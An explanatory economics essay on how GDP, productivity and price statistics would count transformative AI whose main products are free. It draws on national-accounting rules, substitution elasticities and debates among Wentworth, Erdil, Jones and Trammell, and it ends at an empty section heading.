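# Could national accounts detect transformative AI if its main products are free?

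## What GDP, productivity and price statistics count

National accounts are government statistics that add up what an economy produces, earns and spends. The best-known figure in them is gross domestic product (GDP), which economists use to track growth and productivity and, with less justification, living standards. The accounts rely on market prices, so products without a price are hard to measure. ChatGPT, the chatbot of the US company OpenAI, had 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of November 2026, according to an OpenAI product lead cited by the research firm Sacra. Most of them pay nothing. eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026) gives February figures of about 900 million weekly users and a little over 50 million consumer subscribers, or roughly one subscriber for every 18 users. *Making AI Count*, by the economists Coyle and Poquiz (2025), gives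 15.5 million subscribers among 400 million users for the spring of 2025, or about one in 26.

Sales records include the monthly fees that AI subscribers pay, but not the homework help, translations and answers to medical questions that everyone else gets free. If AI advanced very fast and most of its products were free, how much the official figures moved would depend first on what they are designed to count.

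### GDP and its boundary

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Fundamental Concepts* (2019), a chapter of the handbook for the US national accounts, defines GDP as the market value of the goods, services and structures that an economy produces in a period. Statisticians can measure it in three ways. They can add up final spending (household consumption, business investment, government spending, and exports minus imports). They can add up the incomes that production generates (wages, profits, depreciation, and taxes on production less subsidies). Or they can add up each industry's value added, which is its sales minus its purchases from other industries.

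If a car sells for $20,000 and includes $400 of tyres from another firm, final spending is $20,000. Value added is also $20,000, with $400 at the tyre plant (assuming it buys no inputs) and $19,600 at the car plant. The wages, profits and taxes from making the car add up to the same amount. In practice, the calculations use different data and differ slightly, so American statisticians publish both the gap between the spending and income totals and the average of the two.

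The tyres are an intermediate product because the car plant uses them up in making something else, so GDP does not count them separately. The car is a final product. In 2007 the gross output of all US industries, which includes intermediate products, was $26.2 trillion, while GDP was $14.5 trillion. Whether a product is intermediate or final depends on how the buyer uses it. A household that pays $20 for a month of chatbot access buys a final service, and GDP is $20 higher. A law firm that pays the same $20 buys an intermediate input, and GDP rises only if the firm then produces more or better legal work.

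GDP leaves out activities that fall outside what accountants call the production boundary. The international rulebook, the System of National Accounts, requires that some person or institution control the activity and take responsibility for it, so harvesting trees in a wild forest counts as production but their natural growth does not. The rulebook also excludes housework, do-it-yourself repairs and care for one's own family, though these are production in the ordinary sense. It does so partly on the grounds that such work has little effect on the rest of the economy, and partly because including it would make the accounts less useful for established purposes such as following the business cycle.

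GDP can include a service even when no money changes hands. American statisticians count the rent that homeowners could have charged for their own houses, value government services at what they cost to provide, and estimate the worth of free banking from the interest that depositors give up. But Coyle and Poquiz point out that the standard framework has no explicit entry for a chatbot's free tier in household consumption, so it is not counted there.

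### From nominal to real GDP

Nominal GDP values each year's output at that year's prices, so it can rise because people produce more or because they charge more. Simon Kuznets faced this problem when he led the first official estimates of US national income. *National Income, 1929-1932* (Kuznets, 1934) found that the income paid out to individuals fell 40% in dollars over those three years. Prices fell by about a fifth, and Kuznets put the loss of purchasing power at perhaps 25%. He gave that figure with some reluctance because the best cost-of-living index he had covered only urban wage earners and took its weights from a survey fifteen years old.

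Agencies now make the correction product by product. They record the price of the same item in successive periods, turn those prices into an index, and divide spending by the index (called a deflator when used this way) to get a quantity. If spending on restaurant meals rises 5% while meal prices rise 3%, the quantity of meals has risen about 2%.

Tracking the price of "the same item" is hard because products improve. American statisticians treat better quality as more quantity, so an improved product at an unchanged price goes into the index as a price fall. In one method, hedonic adjustment, they describe a computer by its characteristics, such as speed and memory, and estimate what an older set of characteristics would cost today. The economics blog Conversable Economist illustrates the effect with the US consumer price index for computers and related goods, which fell by three-quarters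 between 2005 and 2018. Shoppers' bills did not fall nearly that much, because people bought better machines, and a dollar of computer spending in 2018 counted as four dollars at 2005 prices. Coyle and Poquiz expect AI to strain these methods, since developers keep improving a system through fine-tuning and user feedback without changing its price.

What remains is to combine thousands of quantities into one growth rate. Under chain-weighting, statisticians compute growth between two adjacent periods using the spending shares of those same periods, then link the results year after year. As an approximation:

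growth of real GDP = the sum, over all products, of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

Suppose an economy has two products, one of which is a chatbot subscription. Its price stays the same from one year to the next, but a statistician judges the second year's version to be 25% better.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth in quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant meals | 100 at $9 = $900 | 102 at $9 = $918 | 2% |
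| Chatbot subscriptions | 10 at $10 = $100 | 10 at $10 = $100 | 25%, all of it quality |
| Nominal GDP | $1,000 | $1,018 | |

With the first year's shares, real growth is 0.9 × 2% plus 0.1 × 25%, or 4.3%. With the second year's prices it is 3.9%, because a unit of chatbot quality has become cheaper and counts for less. The US accounts use a Fisher index, the geometric mean of the two calculations, which gives 4.1%. Nominal GDP grew only 1.8%. If the statistician had missed the improvement in the chatbot, measured real growth would also have been 1.8%.

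A product's weight, meaning its share of spending, matters as much as the judgement about its quality. A 25% improvement in a product that accounts for a tenth of all spending adds about 2.5 percentage points to growth. The same improvement in a product that accounts for a thousandth of spending adds 0.025 points. A product that nobody pays for has no weight, however quickly its use spreads.

### Productivity

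Labour productivity is real output divided by hours worked. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is the part of output growth that growth in measured inputs does not explain. With capital and labour as the only inputs, and their shares of total income as weights:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × growth in hours)

The numerator of TFP is the same real output as before, even though TFP looks like the natural place to search for AI because economists read it as a rough gauge of technology. The Bureau of Labor Statistics builds its US productivity estimates partly from GDP, as the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2021) explains.

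If hours rose 1% and capital rose 2.5% in the two-product economy, and labour receives 60% of income, inputs account for 1.6 points of growth. Measured labour productivity then grows about 3.1% and TFP 2.5% if the statistician captures the chatbot's improvement, but only 0.8% and 0.2% if not. The full error in output growth carries over to both productivity measures, making an economy with healthy technical progress look nearly stagnant. Weak productivity figures are therefore poor evidence that weak GDP figures are correct, because they omit the same gains in output.

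When the product that improved is equipment that businesses buy, such as a server, the net error in measured TFP could have either sign. If statisticians miss the improvement, they understate the output of servers, which lowers measured TFP. They also understate the capital of every firm that uses one, which raises measured TFP.

### Consumer surplus and Kuznets's warning

Consumer surplus is the most that users would pay for a product minus what they do pay. Suppose five people would pay at most $50, $40, $30, $20 and $10 a month for a chatbot. At a price of $15, four of them subscribe. The chatbot is worth $140 a month to them and they pay $60, so their surplus is $80. If the company then makes it free, all five use it and total surplus rises to $150, while household spending on it falls from $60 to zero.

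GDP is designed to include the $60 of spending and exclude the $80 of surplus. Final spending has to equal income, and no one receives the $80 as a wage, profit or tax. Statisticians can also observe prices, but surplus depends on what each person would have been willing to pay, which isn't recorded. Deflators do capture some *changes* in surplus. If the price falls from $15 to $13, the four subscribers save $2 each, and the saving is counted as real growth. A price index cannot capture the surplus from a wholly new product when it first appears, because the index has no earlier price to compare.

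Readers of the accounts have tended to forget this from the start. In 1932 Senator Robert La Follette had the Senate order the first official study of national income. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), he wanted more federal spending to end the Depression, and deciding where to spend the money required better data than anyone had. Kuznets managed the study, which reached the Senate in January 1934. In the opening chapter of the U.S. Senate's *National Income, 1929-32*, he warned that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". His immediate reasons were that the total doesn't show how income is distributed or how hard and unpleasant it is to earn.

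Kuznets accepted some uses of the figures as a guide to welfare. On the preceding page he calls price-adjusted income per head "illuminating of movements in the nation's economic welfare". But he objected to inferring that a 30% fall in real income means a 30% fall in welfare, or that a country with twice the income is twice as well off.

Another of his caveats is closer to the problem of free AI. Kuznets left out the unpaid work of housewives in some 30 million families, which he thought "must be imposing indeed", because he had no reliable way to value it. He added that the omission made his figures a worse index of productivity in those years, because the market economy was shrinking while families did more for themselves. A household that replaces a paid tutor with a free chatbot moves activity out of the statistics in the same way.

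People still misread GDP as a measure of welfare. Jorgenson (2017), in *Production and Welfare*, attributes this to the lack of a welfare measure in the national accounts.

### Welfare, output and capability

Transformative AI usually means AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Some authors instead define it by a large acceleration of economic growth, which makes GDP part of the definition. Takeoff is the period in which AI's effects go from notable to overwhelming, and writers describe it as fast or slow.

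Someone looking for transformative AI in official statistics could be looking for a rise in welfare, in measured output or in what AI systems can do. These are easy to confuse, but one can rise without much change in the others. A free chatbot that helps a billion people raises welfare but may barely affect measured output. Building data centres raises output during construction, whether or not anyone later finds a good use for them. If a company trains a far stronger model and keeps it in-house, capability jumps but consumers are not yet better off. Output rises a little, because American statisticians have counted research and development as investment since 2013, but the increase is roughly what the company spent, regardless of what the model can do.

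In a May 2026 study for the Peterson Institute for International Economics, summarised on the blog Conversable Economist, Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey estimate that spending on AI computing power is about $250 billion a year. After adjusting for more efficient chips and algorithms, they find that the quantity of AI is growing by more than 2,000% a year, far faster than the spending. They say AI revenue has grown only modestly because the price of any given level of capability falls almost as fast as the quantity rises. Semiconductor output, adjusted for quality, also grew enormously for decades while the industry's share of GDP stayed small. Neither the spending figure nor the quantity figure measures what users gain. The blog's author notes that extra speed and power may be worth a lot up to some point and little beyond it, so a twentyfold rise in quality-adjusted AI need not raise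 its value nearly as much.

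## Where a free AI service enters the accounts and where it drops out

A letting agent and a tenant may paste the same lease into the same free chatbot. The hour this saves the agent can raise GDP, but the tenant's better understanding of the lease usually won't. What statisticians record depends on who uses the answer, what that person would have done without it, and who pays for the computing.

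### Free AI as a business input

Suppose a wedding photographer covers 100 weddings a year at $2,000 each and buys $40,000 of inputs from other firms, so value added is $160,000. The photographer starts editing with a free AI tool and covers 110 weddings in the same working hours. If the price holds, sales rise to $220,000 and value added to $180,000. If rivals do the same and the price drops to about $1,818, sales stay at $200,000, but the deflator for wedding photography falls 9% and real sales are again up 10%. The gain shows up in GDP as long as couples want the extra weddings photographed.

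No entry in the accounts would connect that gain to AI. Statisticians would see more weddings from the same hours and cameras, and the difference would end up in TFP. Coyle and Poquiz compare this to the steam engine. If anyone at the time had compiled tables of what each industry bought from the others, the tables would have shown more engines and more cotton but not the factory system. Surveys help only a little. Two British surveys from 2023 and 2024 found that about a fifth of firms were using or testing AI, but such surveys typically don't ask how much AI a firm uses or what kind.

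The gain from AI can disappear from the accounts where statisticians measure output by its cost, as they often do for public services. If a benefits office uses AI to process the same claims with fewer staff, its wage bill falls and its measured output falls too. If the office keeps its staff and uses AI to make better decisions, its measured output stays the same.

### Household uses that replace nothing paid

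Suppose a tenant asks a free AI service to explain a lease and would not otherwise have paid a lawyer to do it. No money changes hands and no other spending stops, so GDP doesn't change. It would change only indirectly, for instance if the tenant used the evening this saved to work paid overtime.

This omission is deliberate. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter for the 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, excludes the effects of a free digital product on prices and volumes when the product doesn't directly replace a priced one. To include them, statisticians would have to assume what the tenant would have paid, and different reasonable assumptions could produce different growth rates from the same data.

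### Dropping a paid service

Free AI can also replace something people used to buy. Suppose GDP consists entirely of one household's spending of $10,000 a year, including $100 for a tax preparer. The household then switches to a free AI assistant that prepares the same tax return. The effect on real GDP depends on what happens to the preparer and how statisticians classify the assistant.

| Real GDP at the old prices | Assistant treated as a new, unpriced good | Assistant treated as the same tax service at a price of zero |
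|---|---|---|
| The preparer takes a restaurant job, and the household spends its $100 on the extra meals | $10,000 (no change) | $10,100 (up 1%) |
| The preparer stays idle | $9,900 (down 1%) | $10,000 (no change) |

In the top row, the economy produces $100 more in meals, and the tax return still gets done. A statistician who ignores the assistant records $100 of meals in place of $100 of tax work. One who counts the assistant as tax preparation also includes the return at its old price of $100. In the bottom row, nobody cooks extra meals, so the household's $100 either stays in the bank or pushes up the price of existing meals.

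The United Nations draft supports the right-hand column in principle. When a free product directly replaces a priced one, the same spending buys more and the deflator should fall. But the draft concedes that compilers of price indexes usually miss the saving when households switch to a cheaper supplier, partly because they worry about unobserved differences in quality. A tax preparer may also sign the return and deal with the tax office afterwards, so the assistant isn't obviously the same service. The price index follows the fees of preparers who are still in business, and those fees may not fall. The left-hand column is therefore the more likely result.

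Coyle and Poquiz think AI could produce many cases that fit the bottom left cell, at least for a while. If a chatbot accurately sorts patients by urgency, the health system may record fewer consultations even though patients do just as well. They call this "output-saving" technical change, a term from the economists Hulten and Nakamura.

The largest gain in the table is only 1%, which is the tax preparer's share of spending. Whenever a free product replaces a paid one and people use the same amount as before, the gain at old prices cannot exceed the paid product's share of spending. Replacing services that make up 5% of spending therefore adds at most 5% to real GDP, as a one-time gain. *Measuring Consumer Inflation in a Digital Economy* (2019), an OECD working paper, applies similar arithmetic to all the household products that digital technology might have led statisticians to mismeasure.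 These made up 32% of household spending in 2015. Even with the largest plausible error for each product, consumer price growth that year would have been overstated by slightly less than 0.6 percentage points.

The limit depends on people using the same amount of a service once it becomes free. If the household consulted its free assistant every day and a statistician valued each session at the preparer's $100, the year's tax advice would come to $36,500, more than three times the household's total spending. Nobody would have bought that much advice at $100 a session, so that price is a poor measure of what the extra sessions are worth.

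### Who pays for the free tier

Some chatbot users pay for a subscription, and that money enters GDP. Roughly one in 18 users subscribes, so a $20 monthly fee has to cover the subscriber's own computing and part of the cost of serving the other 17. The accounts record $20 of AI consumption for the subscriber's household and none for the other 17.

The United Nations draft treats this as a problem of composition only, on the grounds that the free and paid versions together bring in at least enough revenue to cover the supplier's operating costs, so the supplier's total output is measured correctly. A developer that pays for its free tier with investors' money doesn't meet that condition. Suppose it rents $10 of computing from a data centre to answer free users and earns nothing from them. If the data centre buys no inputs, value added is $10 higher there and $10 lower at the developer, so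 GDP is unchanged. The investors' money makes no difference, because raising funds isn't production. If a government department offered the same chatbot free, accountants would value the service at cost and GDP would be $10 higher.

Advertising enters GDP less directly, as part of the value of the products advertised. Suppose a shoe company spends $5 on chatbot advertisements for each $100 pair of shoes it sells. Advertising is an intermediate product, so GDP includes $100 for the shoes, of which $5 is value added at the chatbot's developer and $95 at the shoe company (again ignoring other inputs). The buyer has helped to pay for the chatbot, but the accounts record only the shoes as consumption. According to the United Nations draft, the platform is "itself the user of the free services" and the benefit to households is a side effect of producing advertisements. Some economists would instead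 record a barter, in which users exchange their attention or data for the service. The draft encourages countries to estimate the value of households' use of free platforms from the cost of providing it, but in an optional account separate from GDP.

### Results that anyone can use

In October 2026 OpenAI released AI proofs of several well-known conjectures. One was the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answer to many optimisation problems. OpenAI also announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Anyone can read the proofs for free.

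At most, the accounts would record what the research cost, as they do for other research and development. Even that is uncertain. *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, a guidance note for the 2025 rules from the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, gives the existing definition of intellectual property as knowledge that its developers can sell or use to their own benefit because something restricts its use by others. A published proof fits that definition poorly, since anyone can use it.

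A later United Nations draft treats free software similarly. When a non-profit gives a program away, the draft values the program at what it cost to produce, even if a commercial program with the same abilities sells for a known price.

Free knowledge can still raise GDP when a firm uses it in a product. Turner (2025), who chaired the UK's Financial Services Authority from 2008 to 2012, doubts that this effect lasts. His example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's database of predicted protein structures, which he expects to make drug discovery faster and much cheaper. Once a drug loses its patent, its price falls towards the cost of making it, and Turner argues that its contribution to measured GDP then "collapses". He imagines a drug in 2070 that gives everyone a healthy life of 100 years, is made in automated factories and adds almost nothing to global GDP.

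Turner is right about nominal GDP. Real GDP is less clear, because the drop in price counts as growth if statisticians treat the unbranded drug as the same product as the branded one. With his drug for 2070, people would be healthier, so they would buy far less hospital care and could work for longer. The drug itself might barely appear in GDP, but its effects on spending and employment could be huge.

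### What the 2025 rules change

In June 2025, the UN Economic and Social Council adopted a resolution, *System of National Accounts 2025*, that recognises the new edition of the national accounting standard as an update for developments such as globalisation and digitalisation. The previous edition, from 2008, didn't mention AI, though accountants could already count AI programs as software. The new edition lists AI as a type of software and encourages countries to report it separately. This will make it easier for analysts to see how much firms invest in AI, but reporting an existing item separately adds nothing to GDP.

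The treatment of data does change the total. When a firm collects and organises data that it will use in production for more than a year, the spending now counts as investment, usually valued at cost. This includes data sets for training AI. If a firm builds its own AI, the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts recommends leaving the cost of training data out of the AI's value to avoid counting it twice. Under these rules, people whose conversations become data aren't producers, and clicking "accept" on a licence agreement isn't a service, so their side of the exchange has no value in the accounts.

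The new rules describe AI mainly as something a firm owns, but most people use it as a service. During the consultation on the draft, one respondent complained that the section on AI didn't mention AI services. According to the United Nations' *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation*, the proposed fix was to add the words "including artificial intelligence computing services" to a sentence about cloud computing.

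Valuing things at cost can make investment appear to fall when AI makes them cheaper to produce. Suppose a company used to pay its programmers $100,000 to write a program for its own use and can now get the same program for $5,000. Recorded investment falls by 95%. Adjusting for price changes may not correct this, because the United Nations draft lets statisticians estimate the quantity of in-house software from the quantity of inputs by assuming that productivity hasn't changed. Real investment then falls by 95% too, although the company has the same program. The draft also lets them use a productivity trend from a related activity, which would help if that trend came close to matching the gains from AI. Coyle and Poquiz see the same problem with advertising jingles, films and other creative work that AI can generate for almost nothing.

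### What still escapes

Coyle and Poquiz expect official statistics to remain poor at showing how AI changes the way firms work. In their example, a newsroom lets AI draft routine articles and keeps a smaller team to edit and check them. The remaining staff do a different job but keep the same occupational code, "journalists and newspaper editors". The airline Qantas saved fuel by using AI to plan better flight routes. That kind of saving enters the productivity figures only as part of the TFP residual, where nobody can distinguish it from other efficiency gains.

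Changes in quality are even harder to measure. Hedonic adjustment suits cars and computers, whose features are visible and fairly stable, but an AI service may improve several times a year in ways that no specification sheet lists.

The rule-makers have wavered on how to record AI that improves with use. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts discusses a clothing company whose AI helps stylists choose what to send each customer and improves as customers return what they dislike. The group wanted the improvement recorded as a fall in price if the company rents the AI, or as a larger flow of capital services if the company owns it. The later United Nations draft does not count such learning as investment, for the practical reason that it costs little. Statisticians may assume that the AI lasts longer or wears out more slowly, but this is a poor way to capture gains that come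 from the AI doing its job better.

The last gap Coyle and Poquiz identify arises when AI services cross national borders. The computers that train and run an AI system may be in several countries, and its developer in yet another. When a British firm pays an American one for AI, statisticians can use the record of the payment to estimate imports. When a British household uses the free version, there is no payment, so Britain records neither consumption nor an import. The spending on chips, buildings and research appears in the accounts of the countries where the developers and data centres are. People elsewhere could come to rely heavily on free AI with hardly any trace of it in their own national accounts.

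### Whether transformative AI could stay out of GDP

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects GDP to leave AI "super undervalued". In a passage quoted in Nominal News' *GDP Will Reflect “AI”, But How Focused Should We Be On It?*, he considers how a data centre full of geniuses would show up in the figures. GDP would include the chips and energy it used and the price of the tokens it produced (tokens are the small units of text in which developers sell AI output), but it wouldn't clearly reflect the value of whatever the geniuses had invented. Patel compares this to the internet, many of whose products are free.

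The accounting rules support Patel's view more than the internet comparison does. Competition can push the price of tokens down towards the cost of producing them. The accounts record research and in-house software at cost, and may not record answers to free users at all. If $1,000 of tokens yields the design for a far better battery, the accounts show at most $1,000 until someone builds and sells the battery. The economist DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, is similarly confident that AI will benefit its users substantially and doubtful about its effect on GDP and profits.

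Turner adds that firms will use much of the AI they do pay for to compete with one another. Lawyers can now search every possible precedent before a case, but opposing lawyers can too, so neither side gains a lasting advantage. Marketing departments can write more persuasive messages, but if their competitors do the same, consumers are no better off. Turner concludes that such contests add nothing to growth or welfare.

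His claim holds for disputes between companies. If two manufacturers each spend another $1 million on AI-assisted litigation, they are buying an intermediate product, and GDP doesn't rise unless their own final output does. But if a divorcing couple spends more on AI-assisted litigation against each other, the fees count as household consumption and GDP rises. Zero-sum uses of AI can therefore leave GDP flat or make it overstate the benefits.

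Nominal News replies that cheap production, including production by AI, does show up in GDP. The best argument for this is that AI frees resources for other uses. A household that no longer pays for tax advice has $100 to spend elsewhere, and the former tax preparer can make something else that people will buy. Firms that get free designs, software or analysis use them to produce homes, medicines and machines, which still have prices. AI could transform production without moving GDP only if the people it replaced stayed idle, or if most of the extra output was free or something statisticians can't measure. Patel's own example would be hard to keep out of the statistics for long, because useful inventions mostly reach people as things they buy.

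This reply is convincing for AI that changes how firms make priced goods, but much less so for free services that households use directly. It also doesn't imply a sudden jump in GDP. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes illustrative calculations by the economist Charles Jones. In one, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. The blog's author expects changes on that scale to take a few decades. Spread evenly over 25 years, a 19% gain adds about 0.7 percentage points to growth each year, so GDP would include AI's contribution without any single year looking unusual.

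## What happens to real GDP when goods become nearly free

Real GDP might grow slowly through a technological upheaval even if statisticians could record the price and quality of every product, including every paid AI service, without error. A product's weight in the index depends on how much people spend on it, and spending on a product often shrinks when its price collapses. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether slow growth would then be misleading or would fairly reflect what the technology had done for people.

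### Apples and brass

In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth asks why US real GDP has grown only about sixfold since 1960. In 1960, his laptop or smartphone alone would have cost at least a hundred times the average annual income, if anyone could have made it. To explain the modest growth, he imagines an economy that produces only apples and brass, in which someone discovers a much cheaper way to make brass.

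| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | 3 at $1 | 3 at $1 | none |
| Brass | 3 at $1 | 15 at $0.10 | 5-fold |
| Output at year 0 prices | $6.00 | $18.00 | 3-fold |
| Output at year 1 prices | $3.30 | $4.50 | 1.36-fold |

At the later prices, brass is so cheap that a fivefold rise in its output adds little to real GDP. Wentworth estimates that the price of a transistor has fallen by a factor of roughly a trillion since 1960. At recent prices, all the transistors of 1960 were worth almost nothing, and the enormous growth in their number adds little to real GDP. He concludes that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least.

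He draws a lesson for AI. Some people expect AI to arrive smoothly because GDP has grown smoothly through every earlier revolution. Wentworth thinks the smooth curve is almost no evidence either way, because even after a huge jump in AI statisticians would use post-jump prices, and something would still be scarce. He suggests paintings by the old masters. (They are a poor example, since GDP includes a dealer's commission on an old painting but not the painting.)

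The most obvious objection is that official real GDP doesn't use one recent year's prices. The United States switched to chain-weighting in 1996, and a commenter called Bethel pointed out under Wentworth's essay that nearly all OECD countries have adopted it. For apples and brass, the Fisher formula gives 2.02-fold growth, and later price falls don't erase growth that statisticians have already recorded. Wentworth had mentioned chaining himself, but he thought his conclusion still held over long periods because a fast-improving sector raises growth for a few years and then loses its weight.

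Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, argued in the comments that the falling weight can be correct. A price shows what one more unit of a product is worth to buyers compared with one more unit of something else. Weighting small changes by price is therefore the right way to add them up, and a product loses weight when having more of it no longer matters much. Erdil's example is wine made in 2058, which nobody can produce today at any cost. It will be cheap in 2058, but that infinite fall in cost won't transform anyone's life. He also said that real GDP tracks consumers' welfare perfectly, however far any price falls, if people have Cobb-Douglas preferences, meaning that they spend a fixed share of their budget on each product whatever it costs.

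Wentworth answered that he meant the GDP curve would look almost the same with or without a revolution in electronics, so nobody could detect the revolution from the curve. He said he wasn't using GDP to measure welfare. But whether the curve looks the same depends on how much more people buy when prices fall. In his example, the price of brass falls tenfold and purchases rise only fivefold, so brass shrinks from half of all spending to a third. If people had bought ten times as much, brass would have kept its half, and the Fisher index would have shown 3.2-fold growth, which would be obvious on the curve.

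### How much a falling price can add

Economists summarise this response with the elasticity of substitution, *s*. If the price of AI falls 1% relative to other products, people buy about *s*% more AI relative to those products. As AI gets cheaper, its share of spending falls if *s* is below 1, rises if *s* is above 1, and stays constant if *s* equals 1, which is the case of Cobb-Douglas preferences.

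Suppose AI services start at 10% of household spending, while incomes in dollars and all other prices stay the same. If *s* is constant, the price index for everything people buy is

P = (0.9 + 0.1 × p^(1−s))^(1/(1−s))

where p is the price of AI relative to its starting level. (At *s* = 1 the formula becomes P = p^0.1.) Real consumption is 1/P times its original level. The table gives the total gain in real consumption, with AI's share of spending in brackets.

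| Price of AI | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 15% (3.4%) | 26% (10%) | 90% (53%) |
| One hundredth | 21% (1.1%) | 58% (10%) | 990% (92%) |
| One thousandth | 23% (0.4%) | 100% (10%) | 9,990% (99%) |
| Zero | 23% (0%) | no limit | no limit |

With *s* at 0.5, even free AI raises real consumption by only about 23%. Households can spend the tenth of their budget that used to go on AI on other things, which buys 11% more of them. Having unlimited AI to use alongside those things is worth about another 11%. Most of the gain comes from the first tenfold price fall, and almost none is left after a hundredfold fall. With *s* at 1, every tenfold fall raises real consumption by 26%. With *s* at 2, people shift so much of their spending to AI that growth accelerates sharply as the price falls.

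The 23% is how much better off people with those preferences would be with free AI than with AI at its starting price, and it contains no measurement error. A perfect statistical agency would report modest growth because the gain was modest, even if the engineering behind it was a major advance.

Real GDP rises much more when prices fall across many goods than when they fall for only a few. If the price of everything fell by half, real consumption would double whatever the value of *s*. Wentworth uses the same reasoning to explain why growth has slowed over the past few decades. In the industrial era almost every industry improved at once, including housebuilding, which gained plywood, standard timber sizes and indoor plumbing. Recent progress has been concentrated in information technology.

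### Bottlenecks

The left-hand column of the table shows a version of Baumol's cost disease. When a sector's productivity grows quickly, its products become cheap and its share of spending falls, so slow sectors such as live music increasingly set the growth rate of the whole economy. *Violation of Invariance of Measurement for GDP Growth Rate and its Consequences* (2015) illustrates this with two imaginary islands that differ only in what people like to buy. On each, a sector that initially makes up 98% of the economy raises its productivity by 5% a year. After 98 years, the sector is still improving at that rate, but GDP is growing at 2.5% a year on one island and 0.9% on the other.

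Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply similar logic to production. They treat tasks as "weak links", meaning that every task is essential, so total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, based on studies that mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7 for firms substituting capital for labour. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than the elasticity between capital and labour.

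They also look at the share of US business income that goes to computers. It has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. An elasticity below 1 would predict this fall. But the share had first risen from 3.7% during the dot-com boom, so a technology's share of income can rise for years before it falls. Spending on AI could follow the same course, so a rising share today is little evidence of which column of the table AI will end up in.

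Jones (2026) calculates in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that infinite software would make Americans just 2% richer, because software is about 2% of US GDP. The calculation holds the output of everything else constant. If programmers moved to other work, the formula above with *s* at 0.5 would still give only about 4%.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth depends heavily on whether any weak links remain. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only once the last weak links are gone. The historical estimates behind these simulations are rough. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks had been automated by each date, a step they call "heroic".

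*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* objects that new ideas in this model raise productivity across all tasks, when researchers would have strong incentives to work on the bottlenecks. The objection is good because a bottleneck takes up a growing share of spending, so the reward for removing it grows too. Jones and Tonetti's own historical analysis also suggests that it matters a lot whether machines spread to new tasks. They estimate that 87% of the growth in TFP up to 2023 would have disappeared if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950. A chatbot that keeps taking on new kinds of work may avoid the diminishing returns it would soon run into if it only got better at what it already does.

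### Products that are free from the first day

In all of these calculations, AI has some weight at the start. A chatbot that is free from its first day never has any, because nobody spends money on it. Two countries could therefore both end up with unlimited free AI for everyone but record different gains. If AI began at 10% of spending in one country and its price fell to zero over a decade, statisticians there would record a 23% gain with *s* at 0.5. If the developer in the other country charged nothing from the beginning, statisticians there would record no direct gain.

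The formula can't fill the gap. With *s* at 1 or below, it implies that people with no AI have zero real consumption, which is false because people consumed goods and services before AI existed. With *s* at 2, it implies that the arrival of AI at its starting price raises real consumption by 11%. The size of the gain depends on how much people would have paid for the first few units, and there are no recorded sales at those prices.

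maximkazhenkov, a commenter on Wentworth's essay, gives the example of a pill that adds 30 years of healthy life. If the pill starts out expensive and slowly gets cheaper, GDP rises a lot. If the maker sells it for almost nothing from the start, the pill adds little to GDP while much of the health sector collapses, and GDP might even fall. The commenter concludes that "GDP growth has slow takeoff built in as an assumption."

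### Why the order of inventions matters

The substitution example also relied on the assumption that people spend the same share of their budget on each good as they grow richer, if relative prices don't change. Philip Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, has argued since at least February 2025 that real GDP has a deeper flaw when this assumption doesn't hold. He gives the argument at length in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026).

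Trammell begins with the conditions under which real GDP works well. Everyone must have the same preferences, and these must be homothetic, meaning that budget shares don't change with income. We can then define a measure of satisfaction, U, that doubles whenever people consume twice as much of everything. Leaving aside saving, government and trade, real growth is the average growth in the quantities of all products, weighted as before by their shares of spending.

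Shoppers adjust their purchases until each price is proportional to the extra satisfaction from one more unit. A product's spending share is therefore its quantity times that extra satisfaction, divided by the total of the same thing for all products. Because U doubles when all quantities double, a theorem of Euler's makes that total equal to U itself. What remains is

growth = change in U ÷ U

So measured growth equals the growth in satisfaction, U. U depends only on what people consume now, so the order in which inventions arrived can't affect it. Erdil's Cobb-Douglas consumers meet these conditions, and so do consumers with *s* at 0.5 or 2. His defence of real GDP therefore applies to more cases than the one he gave.

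Real people don't have common, homothetic preferences. In Trammell's example, Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than someone who is starving. Without such preferences, two economies can start and end with the same goods yet have different real growth. Suppose people spend 10% of their budgets on music when food is expensive and 30% once it is cheap. A 10% rise in the quantity of music then adds 1% to real GDP if it comes before the fall in food prices, and 3% if it comes after. Unless better music changes the weight of food in the same way, the order of the two improvements affects total growth.

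*A geometrical imaging of the real gap between economies* (2017) constructs three countries with identical starting and finishing conditions but different patterns of productivity growth in between. Standard methods give them annual growth rates ranging from 2% to 3.5%. If those rates lasted 30 years, one economy would appear to have grown 1.8-fold and another 2.8-fold, even though both ended up with the same goods.

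Even as a measure of production alone, GDP should show the same growth for two countries that produced the same quantities as each other 30 years ago and do so today.

### Food and string quartets

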